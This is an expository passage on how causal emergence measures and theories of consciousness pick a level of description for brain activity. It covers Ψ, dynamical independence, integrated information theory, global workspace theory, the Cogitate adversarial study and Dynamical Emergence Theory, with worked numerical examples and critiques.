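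Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, call a large-scale variable causally emergent if it carries information about the system's future that none of the parts carries alone. An example is the parity of three neurons, which is whether the number of active neurons is even, as in 000 or 110, or odd, as in 100 or 111. Suppose each new pattern is random except that it has a 90% chance of keeping the previous parity. No single neuron's activity then predicts anything about the next pattern, but the current parity provides 0.53 bits of information about the next parity.

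Rosas and colleagues use the term causal decoupling when a collective property predicts its own future but not that of any individual neuron. They use the term downward causation when the property predicts an individual neuron's future in a way that no other neuron does. When they apply these terms to recordings, "causation" means that one thing predicts another, which is a weaker claim than that intervening on one would change the other.

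The number of terms in a full decomposition grows so fast with the number of parts that researchers can't calculate it for large systems. Rosas and colleagues therefore propose a simpler test. For a large-scale variable V and parts X₁ to Xₙ,

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ now; V later).

If Ψ is positive, V is causally emergent. For parity, Ψ is 0.53 bits, because the parts contribute nothing. A negative value is inconclusive, because the sum counts shared information once for every part that carries it. For example, if V gives 0.6 bits about its own future and ten electrodes each give the same 0.5 bits about it, Ψ is 0.6 − 10 × 0.5 = −4.4 bits. Counting the shared information only once would give 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 bits.

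### A test on a monkey's reaching movements

Rosas and colleagues tried the test on recordings from 64 electrodes on the surface of a macaque's left hemisphere, made while the animal reached with its arm. They trained a decoder to estimate the wrist's position from the 64 signals at each moment. They used this estimate as V, rather than the wrist's real position, because V has to be computed from the recorded activity.

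On data held back from training, Ψ was 1.275 for predictions 8 milliseconds ahead and stayed positive for predictions up to about 0.2 seconds ahead. The estimate carried very little information about the later signal at any single electrode (0.049 at most), which suggests that much of the effect was causal decoupling.

This result has more ordinary explanations than its name suggests. A wrist hardly moves in 8 milliseconds, so any accurate estimate of its position is a good predictor of the next estimate. A decoder can also gain information by subtracting noise that the electrodes share. If one electrode records a signal plus strong noise and another records only the noise, neither recording alone reveals much about the signal, but subtracting the second from the first recovers it completely. Ψ can therefore be positive even if the neurons under the two electrodes never interact. Rosas and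 colleagues call the analysis a proof of concept. The monkey was awake throughout, so the data can't be used to compare conscious and unconscious states.

### Correcting for shared information

Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, reduce the double counting by adding shared information back. Their first correction adds (n − 1) times the information that all *n* parts share. In the ten-electrode example, this adds 9 × 0.5 bits and raises Ψ from −4.4 to 0.1. Further corrections account for information shared by smaller groups of parts, but take more computation.

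They tested the corrections on groups of ten simulated birds and ten real fish, using the centre of the group as V. Ψ rose from −1.39 to 0.66 for simulated birds that did not avoid one another, and from about zero to 0.98 for the fish. The correction can also change which state looks most emergent. Ψ was highest for flocks that were neither rigid nor scattered when uncorrected, but highest for the rigid flock with the full correction. Brain activity in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics is often highly synchronous, so whether it looks more or less emergent than waking activity could also depend on the correction.

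A corrected Ψ can be positive even when the parts do not influence one another. Suppose two thermometers float in a lake whose temperature varies from day to day but not between two successive readings. Each reading has an independent error with the same variance as the temperature. The average of the two readings provides 0.42 bits of information about the next average, while each reading alone provides 0.29. The uncorrected Ψ is therefore −0.16. Sas and colleagues estimate the shared information as the smallest amount that any part provides, here 0.29 bits. Adding this back gives a corrected Ψ of 0.13. The average is a better predictor only because the errors partly cancel. Electrodes that record a common signal with independent noise would give the same result.

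### How the measures disagree

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, point out that different criteria for emergence can rank the same system differently. The examples above show how much they can differ. The coin in the last row is one of three, all tossed again at every step.

| Variable | Dynamical dependence (bits) | Gain in effective information (bits) | Gain in CP | Uncorrected Ψ (bits) |
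|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two areas' activity | 0 | – | – | −0.14 |
| Merged states in the four-state system | 0 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Parity of three neurons | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Result of a coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Entries are blank where the measure doesn't apply, because these versions of effective information and CP require discrete states and the two areas' activity varies continuously. Ψ for the four-state system is calculated assuming that the states are the four activity patterns of two neurons, that both neurons are active in state D, and that all four states are equally likely at the start.

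All four variables are perfectly independent by Barnett and Seth's criterion, including the coin toss. Nothing predicts the next toss, so lower-level details cannot improve the prediction. *Software in the natural world* (2024) notes that noise can satisfy dynamical independence without any causal structure. The other measures exclude the coin but give conflicting results for parity. Ψ also fails to identify the sum as emergent, because each area separately predicts much of the sum's future.

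Ψ also depends on how researchers divide the system into parts. The three-neuron pattern can be described equally well by its parity and the states of the first two neurons, because these determine the third. But if parity counts as one of the parts, that part alone carries all the information about parity's future, and Ψ falls from 0.53 to zero. Dynamical dependence doesn't change, because it compares parity with the whole pattern. In brain recordings, a variable might therefore be emergent relative to single neurons but not relative to electrodes that pool their activity.

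### Evidence on consciousness

There is little direct evidence that emergence varies with consciousness. *Reduced causal emergence in the brains of chronically unconscious patients*, from Andrea Luppi's group, reported lower emergence in patients with brain injury. Sas and colleagues list it as a 2021 manuscript in preparation. Such a difference would fit the idea that consciousness involves large-scale variables carrying information that their parts lack. But brain injury also destroys connections and can change how much information brain areas share, and uncorrected Ψ is very sensitive to shared information.

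A further problem is that some patients diagnosed as vegetative may be conscious, as their high PCI values suggest. Waking people repeatedly under a steady dose of one drug would avoid both problems.

Luppi and colleagues have also studied synergy in the brain more generally, proposing a "synergistic core" for human brain evolution and cognition. Sas and colleagues cite this work to support the view that redundancy and emergence occur in different places and serve different purposes. Redundancy protects information against the failure of any one part, while synergy depends on combining parts. This makes synergy a reasonable candidate for measuring how the brain integrates information, but it doesn't yet connect synergy to experience, because the brain also processes images that a person doesn't consciously see.

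### Least emergence at the balance point

Measures of complexity usually peak when integration, in which brain areas influence one another, is balanced with segregation, in which they behave differently. Many researchers associate that balance with consciousness. Milinkovic and colleagues used a simulated network of five nodes to test whether emergence also peaks there. Each node models the average activity of 150 excitatory and 50 inhibitory neurons.

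They varied the strength of the connections, which increases integration, and the amount of noise, which makes the nodes act more separately. Combining 20 settings of each gave 400 simulations, each covering five seconds of activity. For each one, they searched for the two- and three-dimensional variables with the lowest dynamical dependence.

Even these best variables depended most on the details, and so were least emergent, when integration and segregation were balanced. They were also easiest to locate in the network then, since the two-dimensional variable consisted almost entirely of the activity of nodes 4 and 5, and the three-dimensional one of nodes 1, 2 and 3. When either coupling or noise dominated, the variables became mixtures of all five nodes and depended less on the details.

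A control simulation in which Milinkovic and colleagues removed the connections helps to explain this result. Dynamical dependence was close to zero at every setting. A node that receives no signals depends only on its own past and noise, so five isolated nodes are more emergent by this measure than a connected network. Milinkovic and colleagues suspect that variables made up mostly of noise also account for the high emergence at high noise levels. They suggest that a large-scale variable may need some dependence on the details to matter to the system.

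If waking activity is close to the balance point, its large-scale variables should depend more on the details than those of a brain far from balance. Luppi's group reported less emergence in unconscious patients, but they used a different measure, Ψ, which compares a variable's predictions with those of its parts. Dynamical dependence measures how much the details improve predictions of the variable from its own past. Consciousness could therefore go with more emergence by Ψ and less by dynamical dependence. Milinkovic and colleagues did not calculate complexity in their simulations, so the contrast with complexity relies on earlier work. They have begun to analyse EEG from 14 people under anaesthesia and from people during a full night's sleep, but so far they have reported only how long the computations take.

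### Linear models, limited data and misleading mergers

Most applications of dynamical independence use linear models and consider only weighted sums, so they miss parity. In the parity example, no neuron's activity is correlated with the later activity of any neuron, and the number of active neurons averages 1.5 whether the previous parity was odd or even. A linear model would therefore treat the system as noise. Milinkovic and colleagues also assume that the signal's statistics stay constant, which makes their method less suited to brief events such as sleep spindles or the response to a sound. The method may still work well for resting activity, which linear models often describe accurately.

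The amount of data affects each measure differently. Ten neurons that are each either active or silent have 1,024 joint states, so calculating effective information requires a table of more than a million transition probabilities. An hour of recording in 10-millisecond windows provides only 360,000 transitions.

Estimates of mutual information from limited data tend to be too high. For two unrelated binary signals, 100 samples give an average estimate of about 0.007 bits, although the true value is zero. Ψ subtracts one such estimate for each electrode, so with 64 electrodes it would be about 0.45 bits too low.

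For dynamical independence, a short recording can have the opposite effect and make a variable look emergent, because researchers can treat a variable as independent if its dynamical dependence does not differ significantly from zero. If the true dependence is 0.01 bits and the model needs one extra parameter to represent it, detecting it with a 50% chance takes about 280 time points. Milinkovic and colleagues acknowledge that a non-significant result is not evidence of zero dependence.

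Merging states can also distort causal claims, as Eberhardt and Lee argue in their 2022 critique of causal emergence, subtitled "When distortions in a map obscure the territory". Suppose stimulating one neuron makes a person see a face, and stimulating another makes them see a house. If a researcher merges the two cases into the single state "one neuron active", the apparent effect of that state depends on how often the researcher stimulated each neuron. If they were stimulated equally often, the state would seem to cause the person to see a face 50% of the time. If the researcher stimulated the face neuron nine times out of ten, the figure would be 90%.

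In the 2025 revision, Hoel discards any merger that changes the system's predicted behaviour over the next five steps. This rule excludes misleading mergers when the transition probabilities are known exactly, as they are in Hoel's examples. Because probabilities estimated from recordings always contain errors, almost no merger would pass, so researchers would have to decide how large a discrepancy to accept.

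### Why emergence need not involve experience

Seth told Quanta Magazine that a useful large-scale description isn't enough to make something emergent, because emergence also requires a particular relationship between levels. Similarly, emergence isn't enough to connect a variable to experience. Ψ is positive for moving shapes in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The corrected version of Ψ is positive for schools of fish, but this isn't evidence that a school has an experience of its own beyond whatever each fish experiences.

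An emergent variable in a brain recording may have nothing to do with experience. Electrical wiring in a laboratory can add a hum at 50 or 60 Hz to the signal from every electrode. The hum's past predicts its future almost perfectly, and knowing what the neurons are doing doesn't improve the prediction. A search for independent variables could therefore find the hum. Filtering would remove it, but a rhythm that controls breathing could pass the same test, and people can breathe without noticing it.

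Experience might also depend on a variable that is not emergent. When a picture on a screen changes, the viewer's percept changes in a way that can't be predicted from the brain's past activity alone. Researchers can allow for this by including the picture in the prediction. In binocular rivalry the pictures stay the same, but the next switch in percept might depend on how fatigued individual neurons are, and the large-scale variable that follows the percept might not contain this information. The variable's dynamical dependence would then be above zero even if it matched the experience exactly.

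Binocular rivalry would be a good test of whether these measures help identify experience. Researchers could search recordings for emergent variables without using reports of what the person saw, and then check whether any of them changes with the percept. Finding one would be impressive because the search would not have been fitted to the reports. But more than one variable might pass this test. In the two-cell example, the weighted sum that follows the seen image and the one that follows the unseen image could each have its own dynamics. Choosing between them would require a further principle, such as integrated information theory's rule that experience belongs to the level with the most integrated information.

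## Theories that name the right level of description

Some theories of consciousness specify which description of brain activity corresponds to experience. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, ties experience to the units and timescale at which a system has the most unified causal power over itself. Global workspace theory ties experience to information available throughout the brain, and Dynamical Emergence Theory ties it to the shape of the paths that neural activity traces.

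### From experience to its physical basis

IIT begins with experience, whereas most theories begin with the brain and look for the activity that accompanies experience. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) start from the claim that experience exists and add five properties that they think every possible experience has. An experience exists for the one who has it (intrinsicality), is this experience and not another (information), is one whole (integration), has definite borders (exclusion) and has an inner structure (composition). For example, someone who wakes up in a white bedroom sees the wall, the bed and their own body in a single scene. The left half of the scene is not a separate experience (integration), the wall behind the person's head is not part of the experience (exclusion), and the body appears on the bed (composition).

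IIT then turns each property into a requirement for the physical system. Albantakis and colleagues take physical existence to mean the ability to have effects and be affected. A conscious system must therefore affect itself. It must do so in a specific way, as a whole and as a definite set of units, and its parts must have causes and effects within it. IIT identifies the experience with the resulting cause–effect structure.

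Someone can accept the five properties without accepting the requirements, because the step between them is what Albantakis and colleagues call an "inference to a good explanation", which is weaker than a proof. The theory's rule for choosing a level depends on the exclusion property, which is also open to doubt. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, consider the property reasonable but not obvious from introspection.

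### Integrated information in two units

Suppose unit A copies the present state of unit B with 80% reliability, and B copies A with 70% reliability. If both are on now, the chance that both will be on at the next step is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If all four starting states were equally likely, the chance would be 0.25, so the present state makes this outcome more likely.

Integrated information measures how much of this influence disappears when the system is cut into parts. If *p* is the chance of the outcome in the intact system and *q* is the chance after the cut,

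φ = p log₂(p/q).

To cut the link from A to B, we replace A's signal with random noise. B is then on half the time, so *q* is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and φ is 0.27. Cutting the link from B to A gives a φ of 0.38. Cutting both gives 0.65, or 0.33 per link. The theory uses the cut that does the least damage per link, on the principle that a whole is only as unified as its weakest point, so the system's φ is 0.27. The full calculation repeats these steps for the past state that most likely led to the present one and takes the smaller result, though in this example the two results are equal.

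If A had no effect on B, cutting the link from A to B would change nothing and φ would be zero. A network in which signals flow in only one direction therefore has no integrated information as a whole.

φ determines which units belong to a conscious system. To describe what the system experiences, researchers would have to repeat a similar analysis for every subset of its units and work out how the causes and effects overlap. The values for all parts of the resulting structure add up to Φ, the theory's measure of how much consciousness there is. Barrett and colleagues would replace Φ with several numbers, because conscious states can differ in more than one way.

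### Choosing the units and the timescale

In IIT, a set of units is conscious only if its φ is higher than that of every other set that shares any units with it. The comparison includes coarser descriptions, so a unit could be a synapse, a neuron or a group of neurons, and its state could cover a millisecond or a second. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) describes how to find the combination with the highest φ, which may include units of different sizes.

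Marshall and colleagues count a grouping as a coarse unit only if it has a higher φ than any smaller set within it and shares no component with another coarse unit. Each unit can have only two states, because a third would introduce causal distinctions that belong to the finer level.

One example from Marshall and colleagues has two small units. If both are on, each has a 95% chance of being on at the next step. If both are off, each has a 5% chance of coming on. If only one is on, the other has a 6% chance of coming on. So when both are off, switching one on hardly affects the other, and cutting the link between them changes little. The pair can also be treated as a single large unit that counts as on only when both components are on. When on, this unit stays on 90% of the time, but when off, it comes on only about 0.3% of the time, so its next state depends strongly on its present one.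 Marshall and colleagues found that φ was higher for the large unit than for the pair, so by their rule the large unit would be the right description.

A later revision of φ reverses this answer. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, argue that a system must leave itself real alternatives as well as favouring one of them. Consider a single unit that stays in its present state with probability *p*, where *p* is at least one half. The earlier measure is p log₂(2p), which is highest when the unit never changes. The revised measure takes the smaller of two quantities:

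φ = min[p log₂(2p), −log₂ p].

This is zero for a perfectly reliable unit and for a perfectly random one, and it peaks at 0.427 when *p* is 0.744. In the two-unit example, the large unit almost never comes on once it is off, so it has few alternatives. Mayner and colleagues found that the pair of small units now has the higher φ. The large unit has the higher φ only if the 5% chance is raised above 9.6%.

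IIT therefore gives a definite rule for choosing a level, but the level it selects depends on a formula that its proponents are still changing. The change is large enough to take a fully deterministic unit's φ from the highest possible value to zero.

### Silent neurons count

Like effective information, φ depends on what a system would do from every possible state, including states that never occur during a recording. Spike trains alone are therefore not enough to calculate it. Two networks could produce the same spikes for an hour and still have different cause–effect structures, because they would have responded differently to some pattern that never arose.

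A silent neuron can contribute to such a structure. If A and B are both off in the first example, φ is still 0.27, because each unit's silence makes the other's silence more likely. If an experimenter then holds B off, the activity at that moment is the same, but A can no longer affect B, so φ falls to zero. According to IIT, an inactive neuron can therefore contribute to experience only if it is able to fire.

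Few other descriptions of brain activity have this consequence. If the neuron would have stayed silent anyway, firing rates, complexity and avalanches would be the same in both cases.

### Why space feels extended

IIT's most detailed account of conscious content concerns space. In *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, Haun and Tononi (2019) argue that an extended visual field consists of countless "spots" of all sizes, and that it feels extended because of how the spots relate to one another. *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* lists four relations: every spot overlaps itself, partly overlaps some others, joins with connected spots to form larger ones, and both includes and lies within other spots.

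A grid of units has the same relations. In a row of four units, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each connected to its neighbours, the pair *ab* is irreducible because splitting it cuts a connection, whereas *ac* is reducible because no direct connection joins its members. Of the 15 possible sets of units, only the 10 without gaps contribute to the cause–effect structure. The sets *ab* and *bc* overlap at *b*, join to form *abc* and lie within it, as spots do. The visual cortex contains grid-like networks in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring places.

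Barrett and colleagues point out that no other major theory has an account of this aspect of experience. They also describe a companion account of time, in which a chain of units connected in one direction produces a feeling of flow. Like structuralism about colour, these accounts match relations within an experience to relations within the brain, but the brain relations come from causal connections rather than similarities between responses.

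This approach separates experience from function. *Of maps and grids* describes two simple systems, a grid and a map, that can both direct gaze towards a bright dot. Explaining how they do so does not explain why a person also sees the dot at a place within an extended field.

The match is weak evidence for IIT, because a grid of any material has the same overlaps. If such a grid had a higher φ than anything overlapping it, IIT would imply that the grid experiences space. More generally, the theory implies that simple forms of consciousness, or something close to it, fill space. Barrett and colleagues don't consider this a problem for the theory, but people who find it absurd will think the spatial account shows how easily the theory's conditions are met.

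### Why nobody can calculate it for a brain

To find the weakest point of a system, researchers have to compare every way of dividing it. A system of 100 units can be split into two groups in 2⁹⁹ − 1 ways, or about 6 × 10²⁹. A computer that checked a billion divisions a second would need about 20 trillion years to check them all. This count leaves out divisions into three or more parts and the choice of which direction to cut. Researchers would then have to repeat the calculation for about 10³⁰ subsets of the 100 units, and again for every coarser description.

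Better algorithms might reduce the number of divisions, but they would still need the probability of each next state given each present state. A hundred neurons that are each on or off have about 10³⁰ possible states, and nobody could set a brain to more than a tiny fraction of them.

Barrett and colleagues raise the more basic problem that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems. The formulas require separate units that change in discrete steps, whereas fundamental physics describes continuous fields. They conclude that researchers have so far computed only proxies for Φ in real physical systems, never Φ itself. A proxy is a different quantity that researchers expect to rise and fall with Φ, so unlike an approximation, it need not approach the true value as the calculation improves.

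The perturbational complexity index is the most successful of these proxies, but it supports IIT only modestly. As Barrett and colleagues note, the results also fit global workspace theory and a weaker version of IIT, in which integration and information help explain consciousness but are not identical to it. The index does not test the rule about levels, since the electrodes determine the scale at which it measures activity.

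### The unfolding argument

Doerig and colleagues argued in 2019 that no experiment could test theories of this kind, even with unlimited computing power. Suppose a unit changes state each time a light flashes, so after three time steps it is on if the number of flashes was odd. It needs a loop because its next state depends on its last one. Three units in a row can produce the same output without a loop. The first registers whether the light flashed at the first step, the second combines this with the second step, and the third adds the third step. Longer sequences need more units, but the outputs remain the same.

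A network with loops can generally be "unfolded" into a larger one without loops that gives the same output for every input over a limited time. IIT assigns no integrated information to the unfolded network as a whole, so according to IIT the original could be conscious but the copy could not, even though both would give identical reports. Since experiments on consciousness rely on reports or other behaviour, Doerig and colleagues concluded that IIT is either false or outside science.

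One reply is that researchers should first test the theory in human brains and then extrapolate. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Tononi's group accepts that similar behaviour need not mean similar consciousness, and infers that typical computers cannot be conscious however they behave. This reply works for experiments that change both a person's brain and their reports, but it doesn't explain why we should trust people's reports if an unfolded system would give the same ones without any experience.

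*When philosophical nuance matters* challenges the argument's idea of function. The unfolded network has the same inputs and outputs, but its internal organisation is different. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on function can count that organisation as part of the function and deny that the two networks are equivalent. This removes the contradiction, but an experimenter would still need evidence that the internal differences matter to experience. *Time consciousness* traces the dispute to the assumption that a system receives an input at one discrete moment and responds at another.

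The unfolding argument is most effective against IIT's claims about machines and other systems unlike us. It is less effective against predictions about what will happen to a person or an animal when part of the brain changes, as long as the change would affect behaviour.

Others defend the theory by accepting that it is risky. Scientific American quotes a commentary in which Anil Seth and Alex Gómez-Marín argue that researchers have a right to be wrong about consciousness and perhaps a duty to be bold. Boldness is useful only if some result could count against the theory, so the prediction about silent neurons is especially important.

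### Testing inactive and inactivated neurons

Takahashi, Pontes Quero and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics*, describe an experiment to test this prediction in mice. A mouse sees two striped patches for 200 milliseconds, one on each side, and licks left or right to indicate where the midpoint between them falls. On some trials, light switches off the parts of V1 in the left hemisphere that are not responding to the patches, while the responding parts continue to work.

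The background on the screen sets how active the other neurons are. In pilot recordings, their activity was indistinguishable from zero with a grey background. With a black background, they fired, but too weakly to have a detectable effect on another brain area. With static visual noise, they did affect that area.

Three theories predict different results. IIT predicts that switching off the unresponsive neurons will disrupt the mouse's experience of the right side of space, even if those neurons were already silent. The mouse would then fail the task as if it were neglecting that side. Neurorepresentationalism, which explains experience as the brain's best model of its surroundings, predicts this failure only if the neurons were active enough to influence other areas. Active inference, which emphasises how the brain chooses actions to reduce uncertainty, predicts changes in speed or accuracy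 but no neglect. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025) compares the three theories in more detail.

IIT's prediction about behaviour is hard to reconcile with how neurons work. If the neurons would have stayed silent anyway and the light has no side effects, every other neuron receives the same signals as before, so the same muscles should contract and the mouse should lick the same way, whatever happens to its experience. If the mice did neglect one side, the most likely explanation would be that the light had removed a few spikes, since activity statistically indistinguishable from zero need not be exactly zero. If they didn't, IIT would fail the test its proponents agreed to. Someone could still defend the theory by claiming that the experience had changed without affecting the report, but that would concede much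 of the unfolding argument.

In February 2025, laboratories in Amsterdam and New York were running the experiment in parallel and were still early in collecting data. They do not appear to have published any results since.

### Global workspace theory and the Cogitate study

Global workspace theory holds that many brain processes run separately and without awareness, and that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, making it accessible to systems for memory, speech, planning and movement. In the neuronal version of the theory, a sudden and widespread rise in activity called ignition starts the broadcast, and the prefrontal cortex plays a central part. The relevant description is therefore functional and large in scale. It must include whether information reaches the rest of the brain, but it can leave out which neurons carry the information and how they would behave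 in states that never occur.

The Cogitate consortium tested this theory against IIT in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*). Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions and the criteria for failure in advance, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants viewed faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds while looking out for rare targets. The researchers used functional MRI in 120 people, MEG in 102, and electrodes inside the skull in 34 patients.

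The tests examined where the brain holds information about an image, how long that information lasts, and which areas synchronise. IIT's supporters expected the physical basis of experience to be mainly at the back of the cortex, where grid-like connections should give a high φ. They predicted that activity there would carry the image's content for as long as the person saw it, and that visual areas would stay synchronised throughout. Supporters of global workspace theory predicted that the content would also appear in prefrontal cortex, with one ignition when the image appeared and another when it vanished. They expected only brief synchrony between prefrontal and visual areas.

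| Test | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | Category and orientation at the back, as predicted | Category in prefrontal cortex, but no reliable sign of orientation |
| How long it lasts | Category lasted, but face orientation faded after 0.5 seconds | Response when the image appeared, but not when it vanished |
| Which areas synchronise | No sustained synchrony between visual areas | Absent on the planned measure, present on a second one |

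Decoders distinguished faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using intracranial recordings from the back of the cortex, and with about 70% accuracy using those from prefrontal cortex. Adding the prefrontal signals to the posterior ones did not improve decoding, which agrees with IIT. Global workspace theory can also accommodate this result, because a broadcast repeats information without adding to it.

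Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex showed activity that lasted as long as the image, but the combined recordings from that region distinguished faces from objects for the whole time the image was shown. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of responses. The method could detect such a pair, because it found one at ten electrodes in visual areas.

The missing second ignition is a serious problem for the version of global workspace theory that its supporters had agreed to test. They have since changed the prediction. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) predicts ignition at the end of an image only if the viewer is aware that the image has ended. The revised prediction would explain the Cogitate result only if people looking straight at the images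 often failed to notice them vanish. The protocol also predicts that the workspace actively maintains the content after ignition, whereas the Cogitate prediction was that the content would persist without detectable activity.

The evidence against sustained synchrony in visual areas is weaker. The intracranial electrode data were only 1.15 to 4.9 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. In a second analysis, which compared changes in signal strength, only four patients had suitable electrodes for testing links between face-selective areas and the earliest visual areas. That analysis found a connection for objects, but it was brief. MEG also found no sustained synchrony, though it blurs nearby areas together.

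Neither failure refutes the core of a theory. Ferrante and colleagues tested claims about where and when the brain implements each theory, and supporters can revise those claims while keeping the mathematics of φ or the idea of a broadcast. Other theories share some of the tested predictions. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that the higher-order theories in which prefrontal cortex supplies visual content also make the prefrontal prediction.

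The study also fails the constant-stimulus check. Every image was easy to see, so the researchers could not compare a seen image with the same image unseen. Sustained information at the back of the cortex might therefore track the image on the retina rather than the experience of seeing it. The hidden image in binocular rivalry shows that this is possible.

Gibbons and colleagues plan to record from single neurons in macaques and mice and to disturb prefrontal activity during similar tasks. The results would favour global workspace theory if silencing the prefrontal cortex removes information about an image from the parietal cortex, and IIT if that information survives at the back of the cortex. This is a better test of causal dependence, although the researchers have to assume that the animals consciously perceive the stimuli.

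Some researchers doubt that such contests are worthwhile. In October 2026, Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen asked in *Neuron* whether grand theories of consciousness have earned their keep. Their answer was no, according to Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*

### Dynamical Emergence Theory

A third approach keeps IIT's demand that experience must not depend on an outside observer, but looks for experience in how activity unfolds. In Moyal, Fekete and Edelman's *Dynamical Emergence Theory (DET)* (2019), the contents of experience correspond to macrostates, which are groups of detailed population states. The dynamics must determine these groups, and the boundaries between them must stay in place as activity evolves, so a researcher cannot draw them wherever is convenient. DET defines an experience as the path the system takes through its macrostates.

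Moyal and colleagues propose to measure the structure of these paths with topology, the study of features that survive stretching and bending, such as holes. Suppose 12 recorded states lie evenly around a circle with a radius of 1, and a disc grows around each one. When the discs reach a radius of 0.26, neighbouring discs touch and enclose a hole, which remains until they cover the centre at a radius of 1. A hole that lasts over such a wide range probably reflects real structure, while one that soon closes may be noise. If the states were spread evenly across the circle's interior as well, no lasting hole would appear.

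According to the theory, the structure of all the paths a system could take determines its capacity for experience, and the structure of the path it does take determines how rich its experience is at the time. A system that could take any path would have no capacity, because nothing in its dynamics would separate one macrostate from another. In the macaque recordings, paths generally had the richest structure during wakefulness, which fits the theory but does not test its claims about content.

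Topology alone could not identify an experience. Hues form a ring, and so do the orientations of a line, since a line rotated by 180 degrees looks the same. Both rings have one hole, but seeing red is nothing like seeing a tilted line. Moyal and colleagues therefore also use geometry, which includes the distances between states. But different systems can share a geometry, so they would face the same difficulty as structuralists.

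Dynamical Emergence Theory is less restrictive than IIT about what a conscious system can be made of. Under the theory, two systems have the same experience if their macrostates have the same pattern of transitions, even if their components differ. Moyal and colleagues still exclude ordinary digital computers, because people decide by convention which voltages count as which symbols.

The theory's prediction about silent neurons is less clear than IIT's. Switching off a silent neuron leaves the present path unchanged, so the richness of the present experience should stay the same. But it could remove paths the system might have taken, reducing the system's capacity.

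The three theories also imply different ways to judge the two weighted sums in the two-cell example from rivalry. Under global workspace theory, researchers would need to find out which sum's value reaches the systems for memory, speech and action. Under Dynamical Emergence Theory, they would look for stable macrostates that change when one sum changes but not when the other does. Under IIT, neither sum would be enough, because experience depends on how the cells affect one another, not on what an outside decoder can read from them. Researchers would have to measure those effects by stimulating the cells, including the silent ones.
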